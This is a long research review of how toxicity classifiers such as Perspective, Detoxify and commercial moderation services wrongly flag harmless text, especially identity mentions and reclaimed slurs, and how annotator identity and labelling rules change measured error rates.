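In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) used real text instead of sentences written for a test. They took the latest 200 tweets from each member of the US House of Representatives as of May 2018 and kept the 1,984 that mentioned an identity. They assumed that politicians would not tweet anything toxic, so they counted every flag as a false positive.

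Perspective flagged 10.3% of these tweets. One flagged tweet read, "When bias drives discipline, black girls miss out on the chance to learn." Others condemned violence by white supremacists or commemorated victims of the Holocaust. Reichert and colleagues concluded that Perspective had trouble distinguishing toxicity from negative sentiment, and the later results on GPT-HateCheck are consistent with that conclusion.

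The 10.3% is a rough estimate, because nobody labelled the tweets and some may have been toxic. Reichert and colleagues do not state the threshold they used for Perspective. They also didn't test tweets that mention no group, so we can't tell how much of the flagging was due to identity terms. Their own classifier flagged only 6.9% of the tweets, which they took as a sign of less bias. But they didn't test it on tweets known to be toxic, so it may just flag less of everything.

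### Five commercial services on four datasets

In the largest audit, *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to Perspective and to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google between March and August 2024. The Google service is part of its Natural Language API and is separate from Perspective.

They used four existing datasets:

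- ToxiGen contains short machine-written statements about minority groups. Its toxic statements are mostly implicit.
- Civil Comments, the archive of news-site comments, has an average of 48 words per text.
- HateXplain contains short posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network, and much of its hate is explicit.
- SBIC, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, contains posts from Twitter, Reddit and hate sites, many of them with implied stereotypes.

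Hartmann and colleagues describe all four datasets as balanced between toxic and non-toxic text. Their accuracy figures imply that about 59% of the HateXplain posts were toxic, but this imbalance doesn't affect the error rates.

To compare the datasets fairly, one can work out the precision that Perspective would have if exactly half of the texts were toxic:

precision = recall / (recall + false positive rate)

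| Dataset | False positive rate | False negative rate | Recall | Precision if half are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 1.2% | 75.4% | 25% | 95% |
| Civil Comments | 3.3% | 20.9% | 79% | 96% |
| HateXplain | 42.3% | 20.6% | 79% | 65% |
| SBIC | 21.8% | 55% | 45% | 67% |

Perspective had high recall and low precision on HateXplain, but low recall and high precision on ToxiGen. Both were high on Civil Comments and fairly low on SBIC. A description such as "high recall, low precision" therefore applies to a tool only on a particular kind of text.

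The differences are consistent with how Perspective was trained. ToxiGen's statements contain few slurs or swear words, so little in the harmless ones would trigger a flag, but Perspective also missed three-quarters of the toxic ones. HateXplain's posts come from places where abusive language is common, and harmless posts there may share much of their vocabulary with hateful ones. Of the HateXplain sentences containing one of the neutral identity terms in the audit's word-swapping test, 85% were labelled as hate.

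Perspective did well on Civil Comments partly because its developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset. Perspective's ROC AUC was 0.97 there, close to the figures in Jigsaw's documentation, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. Hartmann and colleagues also kept only the Civil Comments texts on which all annotators agreed, which removed the more ambiguous ones.

All five services had their highest false positive rate on HateXplain:

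| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% |

Perspective flagged harmless text least often on two datasets, but it missed the largest share of toxic text on every dataset except Civil Comments. Google's Natural Language API missed less toxic text but flagged more harmless text. It flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

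These rates cover all the non-toxic text in a dataset, and much of Civil Comments doesn't mention a group. For individual groups, Hartmann and colleagues published mainly pinned AUC, which combines wrongly flagged harmless text and missed abuse into one score. On ToxiGen, Perspective's pinned AUC was 90% for women but only 72% for Latinos and 73% for LGBTQ people. Perspective ranked texts about the last two groups less well, but either kind of error could explain the lower scores.

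### Changing only the name of the group

Comparisons between groups are difficult because texts about different groups also differ in other ways. A word-swapping test avoids this by changing the identity term and leaving the rest of the sentence alone. Hartmann and colleagues made 34 pairs of terms, such as "gay" and "straight" or "Muslim" and "Christian". They swapped them in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts, then calculated:

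difference = score with the majority term − score with the minority term

A negative difference means that the sentence scored higher when it named the minority. Hartmann and colleagues illustrate the method with the sentence "Being ___ is fun", using the average score from all five services:

| Minority term | Score | Majority term | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.42 | Christian | 0.36 | −0.06 |
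| Jewish | 0.40 | Christian | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.31 | straight | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Black | 0.31 | White | 0.33 | +0.02 |
| Latinx | 0.24 | White | 0.33 | +0.09 |
| Asian | 0.21 | White | 0.33 | +0.12 |
| female | 0.16 | male | 0.18 | +0.02 |

Across all sentences, terms for LGBTQ people raised scores the most, and did so in every service. The effect also depended on the word used, with a mean difference of −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for "LGBTQ+". The effects for women and Black people were fairly small, and terms for Latinos often scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. The test had too few sentences mentioning disabled people to support a conclusion about them.

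The swaps affected the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones. Hateful sentences already score high, so naming a group can't add much. Even with the swaps, none of the harmless sentences in the table would reach a threshold of 0.5.

The choice of comparison also affects the results. In the table, "White" scores 0.33 and "male" 0.18, and in 2017 adding "white" to "I am a man" raised Perspective's score considerably. A small difference between "Black" and "white" therefore doesn't show that naming Black people has little effect, because both words may raise the score.

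Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing seven groups with one another. They filled 333 HateCheck templates with the name of each group and subtracted the median score for the template. Perspective scored sentences higher when they named gay people, Black people or Muslims, and lower when they named women or disabled people. The same groups stand out in its results on GPT-HateCheck:

| Group | Precision | Recall |
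|---|---|---|
| Black people | 84% | 97% |
| Gay people | 90% | 95% |
| Muslims | 96% | 95% |
| Trans people | 99% | 85% |
| Women | 98% | 62% |
| Immigrants | 99% | 58% |
| Disabled people | 98% | 55% |

Perspective caught nearly all the hate against Black people but wrongly flagged more text about them. It wrongly flagged little text about disabled people but missed almost half of the hate against them. To test whether the score shifts contributed to this, Jin and colleagues subtracted each group's average shift from its scores. This raised recall for women from 62% to 78%, while precision fell only from 98% to 95%. For Black people, precision rose from 84% to 89% but recall fell from 97% to 84%.

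In 2020, Röttger and colleagues found no such imbalance. Perspective's accuracy on HateCheck's template sentences was between 79.6% and 80.8% for every group. But this accuracy counted hateful and non-hateful sentences together. If a group's name raises scores, Perspective catches more of the hate against that group but also wrongly flags more harmless sentences about it, and the two effects can cancel out. Groups with similar accuracy can therefore still differ in how often harmless sentences about them are flagged. The 2020 model may also have treated groups more evenly than the later one.

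### Which words and texts caused the errors

Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP to find which words contributed to the services' errors on texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain. SHAP hides different combinations of words in a text and measures how the score changes. The words that most raised Perspective's scores included "terrorist", "queer" and "black" in its false positives from ToxiGen, and "gay", "loser" and "coward" in those from HateXplain.

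This is good evidence that identity terms contributed to the errors, but it doesn't show how often they did, because the analysis left out every harmless text that mentioned gay people and got a low score. The ToxiGen list is also based on only about 47 statements, the number of false positives at a rate of 1.2%.

Hartmann and colleagues then read a sample of 928 false positives from all five services and sorted them by hand. The table shows the main kinds as a share of each service's errors:

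| Kind of false positive | Perspective | OpenAI | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 6% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 18% |
| Description of a hateful topic without endorsing it | 16% | 12% | 16% | 9% | 35% |
| Counter speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Slur in a non-hateful or exaggerated context | 23% | 13% | 16% | 16% | 5% |
| Reclaimed slur | 0% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 0% |

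Neutral mentions made up a much smaller share of Perspective's errors than of the other classifiers' errors. Perspective's overall false positive rate was also the lowest of the five on ToxiGen, and on HateXplain it was about the same as OpenAI's, which was the lowest. Perspective therefore probably made fewer mistakes on neutral statements, where it also did better than the research models on HateCheck. This may be because Jigsaw had spent years adding harmless text with identity terms to its training data.

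The sample is small, however. If Perspective supplied a fifth of the 928 texts, its 6% is only about 11 texts. The two people who sorted the texts agreed only moderately, and they judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful. In the table, Perspective's share for descriptive statements was the same as Amazon's and higher than OpenAI's or Microsoft's, which doesn't support Hartmann and colleagues' claim that Perspective has fewer problems with such statements.

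### Detoxify

Neither Röttger and colleagues nor the 2025 audit tested Detoxify. The best available evidence on it comes from *HateBench*, by Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025). They prompted six language models to write negative, neutral or positive text about 34 identity groups. Three researchers then labelled 3,641 of the texts as hateful and 4,197 as non-hateful. The study used the identity attack score for Perspective and for two Detoxify models, "original" and "unbiased".

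They report precision and recall, from which one can calculate the false positive rate:

false positive rate = recall × (hateful texts / non-hateful texts) × (1 − precision) / precision

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 77.4% | 86.7% | 22% |
| Detoxify "original" | 72.4% | 85.8% | 28% |
| Detoxify "unbiased" | 69.1% | 76.0% | 29% |

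Both Detoxify models flagged more harmless text than Perspective did. The "unbiased" model flagged about as much of it as "original" and missed 24% of the hate, compared with 14% for "original". This result gives no reason to expect fewer false alarms from the "unbiased" model on similar text, but it doesn't prove that Unitary's training against bias failed. The competition behind that model scored toxicity rather than identity attack and measured bias for only nine identities, while HateBench covers 34 groups.

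Perspective wrongly flagged 18.5% of the harmless texts written by GPT-3.5 but 53.7% of those written by GPT-4. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to swearing, which appeared in 17% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 53% of GPT-4's, often in enthusiastic praise of a group. Perspective almost never flagged harmless swearing on HateCheck, but those sentences didn't mention a group, so the combination of a swear word and an identity term may cause the false flags. Both Detoxify models also did worse on GPT-4's texts.

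Shen and colleagues also looked for influential words, but they searched 1,000 random texts from their dataset, whereas the 2025 audit searched only errors. They replaced one word at a time and measured how the score changed. "Gay" had the most influence on Perspective's score, ahead of "inferior" and "burden". They did not publish a list of influential words for Detoxify.

Evidence on Detoxify's false positives remains limited. HateBench's texts are machine-written, and all three classifiers in the table did worse on human-written posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The figures for Detoxify also average over all harmless texts, so they don't show whether its errors are mostly on neutral mentions or on counter speech, as Perspective's were on HateCheck.

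## What happens when a slur is reclaimed?

A reclaimed slur poses the same problem as "Are you gay?" because a friend and a bully can use identical wording. Perspective and Detoxify score only the wording, without accounting for who is speaking, to whom, or how the two of them understand the word.

### How a slur changes its meaning

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) explain in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* that a slur both assigns someone to a group and expresses an attitude towards that group, often disgust or hatred. Members of the group reclaim the word by using it for themselves and each other until it acquires a sense that still refers to the group but is neutral or proud. The old sense survives because other people still use the word as an insult. A reader therefore has to work out which sense the speaker means, and the best clue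 is often whether the speaker belongs to the group.

Some slurs have been reclaimed more fully than others. "Queer" now ranks among the LGBTQ slurs that people are least likely to find offensive. "Dyke" is still taboo, and participants in Dyke Marches use it in public partly to reclaim it. People in the same group also disagree about a word, depending on their age, gender identity, sexual orientation and experience of the word, so moderators can't rely on a list of reclaimed words alone.

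Knowing whether a speaker belongs to the group a slur targets is not enough to tell whether their use of it is offensive. An outsider may quote the slur to report abuse or discuss the word itself, usually without giving offence, and a member of the group can use it to insult another member.

Reclaimed slurs often occur in mock impoliteness, an exchange of insults that neither side takes literally. McKinnon (2017), in *Building a thick skin for each other*, studied a form of it called "reading" in the backstage talk of four drag queens. Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, argue that such insults create solidarity and harden queer people against hostility from outsiders. This works only if both sides recognise that the insults are not meant literally. A newcomer to drag could mistake them for malice, and a tweet reaches many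 strangers who know nothing about the speakers.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States, including contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race*. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

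Díaz and colleagues quote one of the tweets, in which the drag queen Darienne Lake congratulates a friend: "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol." These tweets were compared with racist tweets that got low toxicity scores. Dias Oliva and colleagues concluded that Perspective failed to recognise when conventionally offensive words had a different meaning in LGBTQ speech.

Two different errors could produce this result. Friendly swearing may inflate the drag queens' scores, and white nationalists who avoid slurs may get scores that are too low. A ranking of accounts isn't enough to tell these errors apart or to calculate precision or recall, which require a label for each tweet.

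### One text with two labels

Dorn and colleagues built QueerReclaimLex, a dataset with such labels. They started from three million tweets by about 3,000 users whose profiles listed non-binary pronouns. They picked tweets that contained a slur, seemed not to use it as an insult, and had a high toxicity score from Detoxify. They then replaced the slur with a blank, which left 109 templates such as "intergenerational [slur] friendships are soooo important".

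They filled each blank with eight words in turn: "queer", "dyke", "femboy", "sissy", "transvestite", two harsher slurs for trans people and one for gay men. With 109 templates, this makes 872 possible texts. Only the slur changes between versions of a template, so any difference in score must come from the slur.

Dorn and colleagues recruited six transgender and non-binary annotators through the organisation Queer in AI. Two annotators each labelled every text twice, once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur refers to (an in-group author) and once assuming that the author did not (an out-group author). The labels were "harmful", "not harmful" and "uncertain". The researchers removed 88 cases in which one annotator chose "harmful" and the other "not harmful".

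The annotators judged 15.5% of the texts harmful when the supposed author was an in-group member and 82.4% harmful when the supposed author was an out-group member. They also agreed more often about in-group authors (83% of cases) than about out-group authors (69.5%).

Part of this gap follows from the definition of harm that the annotators received, which gives in-group authors more latitude. Nine of its criteria, including pejorative use of a slur, attacks on a minority and negative stereotypes, apply only if the author is an outsider. Only two apply to everyone: causing a reasonable fear of injury, and defending an oppressive system such as sexism.

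When the annotators judged an in-group text harmful, its author had usually applied the slur to other people. They never judged an in-group text harmful when its author was recalling someone's use of the slur. They were less likely to judge an out-group text harmful if it quoted or discussed the slur, or objected to someone else's use of it.

### How Detoxify and Perspective did

Dorn and colleagues compared the scores from Detoxify and Perspective with both sets of labels. They don't name the Detoxify model but describe it as based on RoBERTa, which fits the "unbiased" model. The last column below is calculated from their rounded precision and recall, as for HateBench, so it is approximate.

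| Supposed author | Share of texts harmful | Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group (752 texts) | 15.5% | Detoxify | 15% | 66% | 0.25 | 69% |
| | | Perspective | 23% | 55% | 0.33 | 34% |
| Out-group (641 texts) | 82.4% | Detoxify | 78% | 47% | 0.59 | 62% |
| | | Perspective | 80% | 28% | 0.41 | 33% |

When the author belonged to the group, 85% of Detoxify's flags were wrong. Flagging texts at random would have done about as well, since 15.5% of the texts in this set were harmful. Detoxify flagged about the same share of the harmless texts as of the harmful ones. Perspective did somewhat better, but more than three-quarters of its flags were wrong.

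When the author is an outsider, precision is much higher, at 78% and 80%, but only because most of these texts are harmful. Flagging texts at random would have given a precision of 82.4%, so both classifiers did slightly worse than chance. Detoxify failed to flag 53% of the harmful texts, and Perspective failed to flag 72%.

A likely reason for the below-chance result is that the harmless out-group texts include counter speech and quotations, which Perspective also often flagged on HateCheck. But only about 113 of the out-group texts were harmless, so a few templates could have a large effect on the result.

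Dorn and colleagues suggest that the classifiers rely too much on the presence of slurs. That can't be the whole explanation, because every text in the set contains a slur and Perspective flagged only about a third of the texts. The specific slur probably matters more. In HateCheck, Perspective flagged every reclaimed use of some slurs but few reclaimed uses of "queer", although Röttger and colleagues had asked members of the groups to confirm that all these uses were realistic.

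### Texts that reveal an in-group author

Some texts show that the author belongs to the group. In one template the author writes "some of us are actually really dumb", and the word "us" gives the membership away. For 464 texts, both annotators agreed that the wording implied an in-group author. A classifier could in principle use such clues, so one might expect better results here. Instead, F1 was very low:

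| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 4% | 60% | 0.08 |
| Perspective | 8% | 47% | 0.13 |

Dorn and colleagues conclude that models perform worst on texts that show signs of in-group authorship, but the rarity of harmful texts in this subset may also explain the low F1 scores. Every recall figure published for the subset is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which implies that only 15 of the 464 texts were harmful. At that prevalence, flagging every text would give an F1 of only 0.06.

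On this reading, Detoxify caught 9 of the 15 harmful texts and wrongly flagged about 216 of the 449 harmless ones (48%). Perspective caught 7 and wrongly flagged about 80 (18%). Both false positive rates for these obvious insiders are high, but they are lower than the rates for all texts with a supposed in-group author, which were 69% for Detoxify and 34% for Perspective. F1 still fell because a smaller share of the obvious insiders' texts was harmful.

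### The effect of choosing tweets by their Detoxify score

The most serious limit of QueerReclaimLex is that Dorn and colleagues kept only tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic. Suppose people post 1,000 harmless tweets with reclaimed slurs and Detoxify flags 100 of them, a false positive rate of 10%. A researcher who tests Detoxify on only those 100 tweets will find a false positive rate of 100%.

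Replacing the original slur weakens this effect, because a milder word can lower the score. That is probably why Detoxify's implied false positive rate is 69% instead of nearly 100%. But the rest of each sentence still comes from a tweet that Detoxify scored high, so the figures overstate how often it flags reclaimed slurs in general.

The selection also makes it unfair to rank the two classifiers on this set. A harmless tweet enters the set only if Detoxify gives it a high score, so the set leaves out harmless tweets that only Perspective scored high. Perspective's higher precision here is therefore no evidence that it handles reclaimed slurs better. Perspective also had higher precision on HateBench, which is a fairer basis for comparison, but that result concerns machine-written text about many groups.

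The source tweets may also be very atypical. *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions* (2023), an earlier study of Twitter users with pronouns in their profiles, found that less than 1% of any group's tweets had a toxicity score above 0.9. If Dorn and colleagues meant something similar by "highly toxic", their templates come from a very small share of these users' tweets.

Tests on a wider range of queer speech give lower error rates. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of harmless examples of queer slang, reports results for two other classifiers at a threshold of 0.5. One, trained on Jigsaw's toxic comments, flagged 7.8% of the examples, and the other, trained to detect implicit hate, flagged 31.2%. Examples with reclaimed slurs got the highest scores, but some ordinary slang scored equally high, including a word that is a vulgar insult for women in mainstream English and means "amazing"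 in queer slang.

These errors matter for research as well as moderation. In the 2023 study, non-binary users appeared to post more highly toxic tweets than men and women. But harmless tweets with swear words also tended to score high, so the difference may partly reflect how people talk rather than how hostile they are. Kristina Lerman, a co-author of both studies, warned in USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) that measurements of speech in gender-queer communities "may not accurately reflect reality".

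### Telling a model who is speaking

Users can include information about the author in a language model's prompt, which they can't do with Detoxify or Perspective. Dorn and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral with three prompts. The plain prompt contained a definition of harm and the text. Another added a sentence about the author, such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post." The longest also included four worked examples, each with an author, a tweet, a harm score and an explanation.

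The false positive rates below are again calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Prompt | Precision, in-group author | Recall, in-group author | Implied false positive rate, in-group author | Recall, out-group author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 18% | 97% | 81% | 64% |
| | Author | 24% | 92% | 53% | 80% |
| | Author and examples | 31% | 90% | 37% | 53% |
| LLaMA 2 | Plain | 19% | 90% | 70% | 54% |
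| | Author | 18% | 92% | 77% | 80% |
| | Author and examples | 40% | 78% | 21% | 81% |
| Mistral | Plain | 24% | 65% | 38% | 32% |
| | Author | 31% | 42% | 17% | 20% |
| | Author and examples | 32% | 28% | 11% | 49% |

Naming the author helped GPT-3.5 but not LLaMA 2, which flagged slightly more harmless in-group texts. With worked examples, LLaMA 2 improved the most of the three models. Mistral also produced fewer false positives, but mainly because it flagged fewer in-group texts overall, and it missed most of the harmful ones. Even in the best case, 60% of the flags on in-group texts were wrong.

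LLaMA 2's improvement is less impressive when the results are split by who supposedly wrote the texts. With the longest prompt, it flagged about 30% of the texts when they were attributed to an insider and about 82% when they were attributed to an outsider. Its precision on texts attributed to outsiders was 81%, no better than random flagging. It apparently treated slurs from outsiders as harmful without distinguishing the cases where the outsider was quoting a slur or objecting to it.

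With the plain prompt, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels. The models' scores depended less on the choice of slur as the prompts gave more context.

All three models are now several generations old, so these numbers are weak evidence of how current models perform. The experiment also told each model whether the author of a post was gay or transgender. Platforms usually don't know this, and many users would object if a platform tried to find out.

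### What leniency lets through

A platform could avoid wrongly flagging reclaimed slurs by ignoring the slurs altogether. But the same rule would protect people who use them as abuse. How many depends on who uses the word on that platform, and the annotators' figures for QueerReclaimLex give a rough idea. Suppose people write 1,000 posts with a slur, of which 15.5% are harmful if an insider wrote them and 82.4% if an outsider did:

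| Share of posts by insiders | Harmful posts, missed if the platform never flags the slur | Harmless posts, wrongly flagged if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 222 | 778 |
| 50% | 490 | 510 |
| 10% | 757 | 243 |

On a forum for queer users, which would resemble the top row, a blanket rule against the slur would mostly silence the people it is supposed to protect. On a site where most people who use the word are outsiders, ignoring it would leave hundreds of harmful posts in place. The table probably understates this harm, because Dorn and colleagues selected seemingly harmless tweets by non-binary users, and outsiders who write their own posts with slurs are likely to be more hostile.

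Retraining involves the same trade-off. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026), an entry in a competition on detecting reclaimed slurs, attributes part of the problem to models learning mainly from examples written by people outside the targeted group. Adding examples from people in the group would lower the toxicity scores of reclaimed slurs, but also of abuse with the same wording.

Agreement between the speakers isn't a reliable test either. Díaz and colleagues, who do not defend such exchanges, point out that two homophobes may happily trade anti-gay slurs. The drag queens' insults differ in that they refer to an identity the speakers share and support people whom others attack. A short post seldom contains enough information to establish this.

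Another possibility is to estimate whether the author belongs to the group a slur targets. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) used a language model to estimate from each tweet and the user's profile how likely the user was to belong to the LGBTQ community. They trained a second model to predict these estimates and combined what it had learned with a hate speech classifier. They assume that members of the community are more likely, on average, to use certain slurs in a reclaimed sense.

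That may be true on average but not in every case. A gay user whose profile doesn't mention their sexuality would get no benefit, while an abuser could add a rainbow flag to their own profile to get it. The method also requires a platform to guess people's sexual orientation or gender identity, and a list of such guesses could do serious harm if it leaked.

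## Who decides whether a flag was a mistake?

Precision and recall compare a classifier's flags with human labels, so the same flags can score differently against different labels. In the test of reclaimed slurs, annotators labeled the same text differently depending on whether its author was an insider or an outsider. Labels also depend on the question raters answer and on who the raters are.

### Toxicity, incivility and hate speech

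Researchers have tested Perspective's toxicity score against labels for offensive language, incivility and hate speech as well as toxicity, so some of the errors they count only reflect different definitions.

The choice of what counts as a mistake has little effect on Perspective's results on HateCheck, which treats a flag on "Artists are parasites to our society" as a false positive although the sentence is toxic. Perspective flagged 33 of the 127 sentences that abuse an individual or an unprotected group. Relabelling all 127 as toxic would raise its precision from 79% to 80% and lower its recall from 89.5% to 86.5%. Its other 570 false positives, mostly on negated hate and counter speech, would still be errors.

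The difference between toxicity and incivility seems to matter more in political research. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) considers it "reasonable to assume" that a toxicity classifier can identify the markers of political incivility, and *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023) uses Perspective's definition for both concepts. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (2022), Frimer, Aujla and colleagues ran a classifier on all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and reported a 23% rise in incivility over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list this study among those that used Perspective's toxicity score to measure another concept without acknowledging the mismatch.

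In *Incivility or Invalidity?*, Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human codes for political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that the highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. A classifier with that F1 might flag every uncivil tweet along with four times as many civil ones, or its precision and recall might both be one-third.

The F1 is low partly because uncivil tweets were fairly rare. A threshold of 0 flags every tweet, which would give an F1 above 0.33 if more than about a fifth of the tweets were uncivil. The low F1 doesn't refute the 23% rise, because Perspective's average score could still follow a real trend if it made the same kinds of mistakes throughout the decade. But the rise could also come from something else that raises toxicity scores, such as more swearing.

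*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of civility in American news and found toxicity models inadequate for measuring incivility in news.

Toxicity as Jigsaw defines it is hard to label because raters have to predict whether a comment would make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. If the same comment drives some readers away and keeps others engaged, the correct label depends on which readers one asks.

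### How one rater can change the result

Most test sets settle disagreements by majority vote. Suppose five raters label ten comments and a classifier flags four of them. All five raters agree that three of the flagged comments and one unflagged comment are toxic. They split three to two on the fourth flagged comment, which quotes a slur to criticise it. The other five comments are clearly harmless.

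| Votes on the fourth comment | The flag counts as | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 non-toxic, 2 toxic | False positive | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |
| 3 toxic, 2 non-toxic | True positive | 100% | 80% | 0.89 |

If one rater changes their mind, precision rises by 25 percentage points, although the classifier and the comments stay the same. If each rater's label counted separately, precision would rise only from 85% to 90%, because the number of "toxic" labels on flagged comments would rise from 17 to 18 out of 20.

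The rule for ties also affects whether a flag counts as a mistake. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) counts a comment from Civil Comments as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. Since 66% of the comments have four raters, many can end in a tie. Under this rule a flag on a tied comment is correct, but under a rule that required more than half it would be a false positive.

The number of raters can also change research findings. Using all the raters' votes, Yue found that replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments. With one rater per comment, the ratio was 1.63.

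### Raters from the groups under discussion

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a rater's identity affects the labels, using 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. A third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third were not labelled as mentioning either group. Each comment got five ratings from each of three pools of American raters: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither.

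On average, the pools' ratings hardly differed. The control pool's odds of rating a comment as more toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. But on about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's mean rating was at least one point higher or lower than the control pool's on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those on which the two pools' means were equal.

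Goyal and colleagues published 12 examples of strong disagreement with Perspective's toxicity score for each. One comment objects to "the 'he did this because he is gay' bigotry". Perspective scored it 0.77, and it was rated toxic in 80% of the control pool's ratings and none of the LGBTQ pool's. Another calls homosexuality a deviation from "normal human behavior". Perspective scored it 0.74, and it was rated toxic in all of the LGBTQ pool's ratings and none of the control pool's. Perspective flags both comments at a threshold of 0.7, and which flag counts as a mistake depends on which pool supplies the labels.

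At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective flags nine of the 12 comments. With majority labels from each source, the results are:

| Source of the labels | Comments labelled toxic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control pool | 7 | 78% | 100% |
| African American or LGBTQ pool, depending on the comment | 5 | 22% | 40% |

These comments are extreme cases, so the figures don't estimate Perspective's usual accuracy. But the figures are consistent with Goyal and colleagues' observation that Perspective's scores were closer to the control pool's labels on most of the comments they examined.

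The study may also understate how much people differ. Applicants had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions as Jigsaw and Google expected, and the recruiting company chose those with the highest accuracy. This probably excluded people with very different ideas of toxicity.

### What raters believe

Members of a group can disagree, so identity alone doesn't explain a rater's labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. The more strongly raters endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). Race mattered less. On average, Black raters scored these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters scored them 3.59.

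A second study, in which 173 raters labeled 571 posts with six raters per post, was closer to how developers usually collect labels. Raters with stronger racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less racist and less offensive. Conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and were especially likely to see racism in posts containing a form of the N-word that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Raters' beliefs can therefore change the labels for both attacks on a group and its members' own speech.

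Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with raters' judgments of how racist the posts were. The correlation was 0.29 for raters who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for the others. They take this as a sign that Perspective, like the first group, underestimates how toxic anti-Black posts are. The evidence is weak, because both correlations are low and the difference between them just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

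### Counting every rater

A majority label treats a comment that three of five raters call toxic the same as one that all five call toxic. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measured how accurate a classifier is if each rater's opinion counts as a correct answer.

They first had to separate real disagreement from carelessness. Some raters of Civil Comments had labelled the same comment twice, which gave 100,696 repeated labels. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability p, the chance r that two of their answers differ is:

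r = 2p(1 − p)

On one group of contested comments, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes p about 0.18. For a yes-or-no label, the share of raters whose usual answer is "toxic" can then be estimated from the observed share s:

corrected share = (s − p) / (1 − 2p)

If 60% of raters call a comment toxic, the corrected share is about 65%. Gordon and colleagues drew ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and compared the classifier's decision with each one. They tested a model built to a popular design from Jigsaw's 2019 competition, and an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label:

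| Classifier | Labels | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition model | Majority | 0.973 | 52.7% | 82.7% |
| | Individual raters | 0.726 | 51.4% | 49.9% |
| Perfect predictor of the majority | Majority | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| | Individual raters | 0.734 | 77.4% | 49.4% |

Recall falls so much because many toxic labels come from raters who were outvoted. If two of five raters call a comment toxic, a classifier that follows the majority doesn't flag it and misses both labels. Even the perfect predictor misses about half of all toxic labels, so better training can't remove most of this loss as long as the classifier follows the majority.

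The exact figures are uncertain. When Gordon and colleagues checked their method on comments that the same people had rated at least three times, the correction closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy between noisy labels and raters' usual answers, so some of the remaining disagreement is probably carelessness. They did not test Perspective or Detoxify, but the competition model was trained on Civil Comments, as was Detoxify's "unbiased" model.

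### The majority or the affected group?

One argument for majority labels is that a platform must make one decision about each comment. If two people find a comment toxic and three don't, the platform can't remove it for only the two. Following the majority means the fewest people disagree with each decision. It also gives everyone the same rule, and the platform doesn't need to work out which group a comment affects or who belongs to that group.

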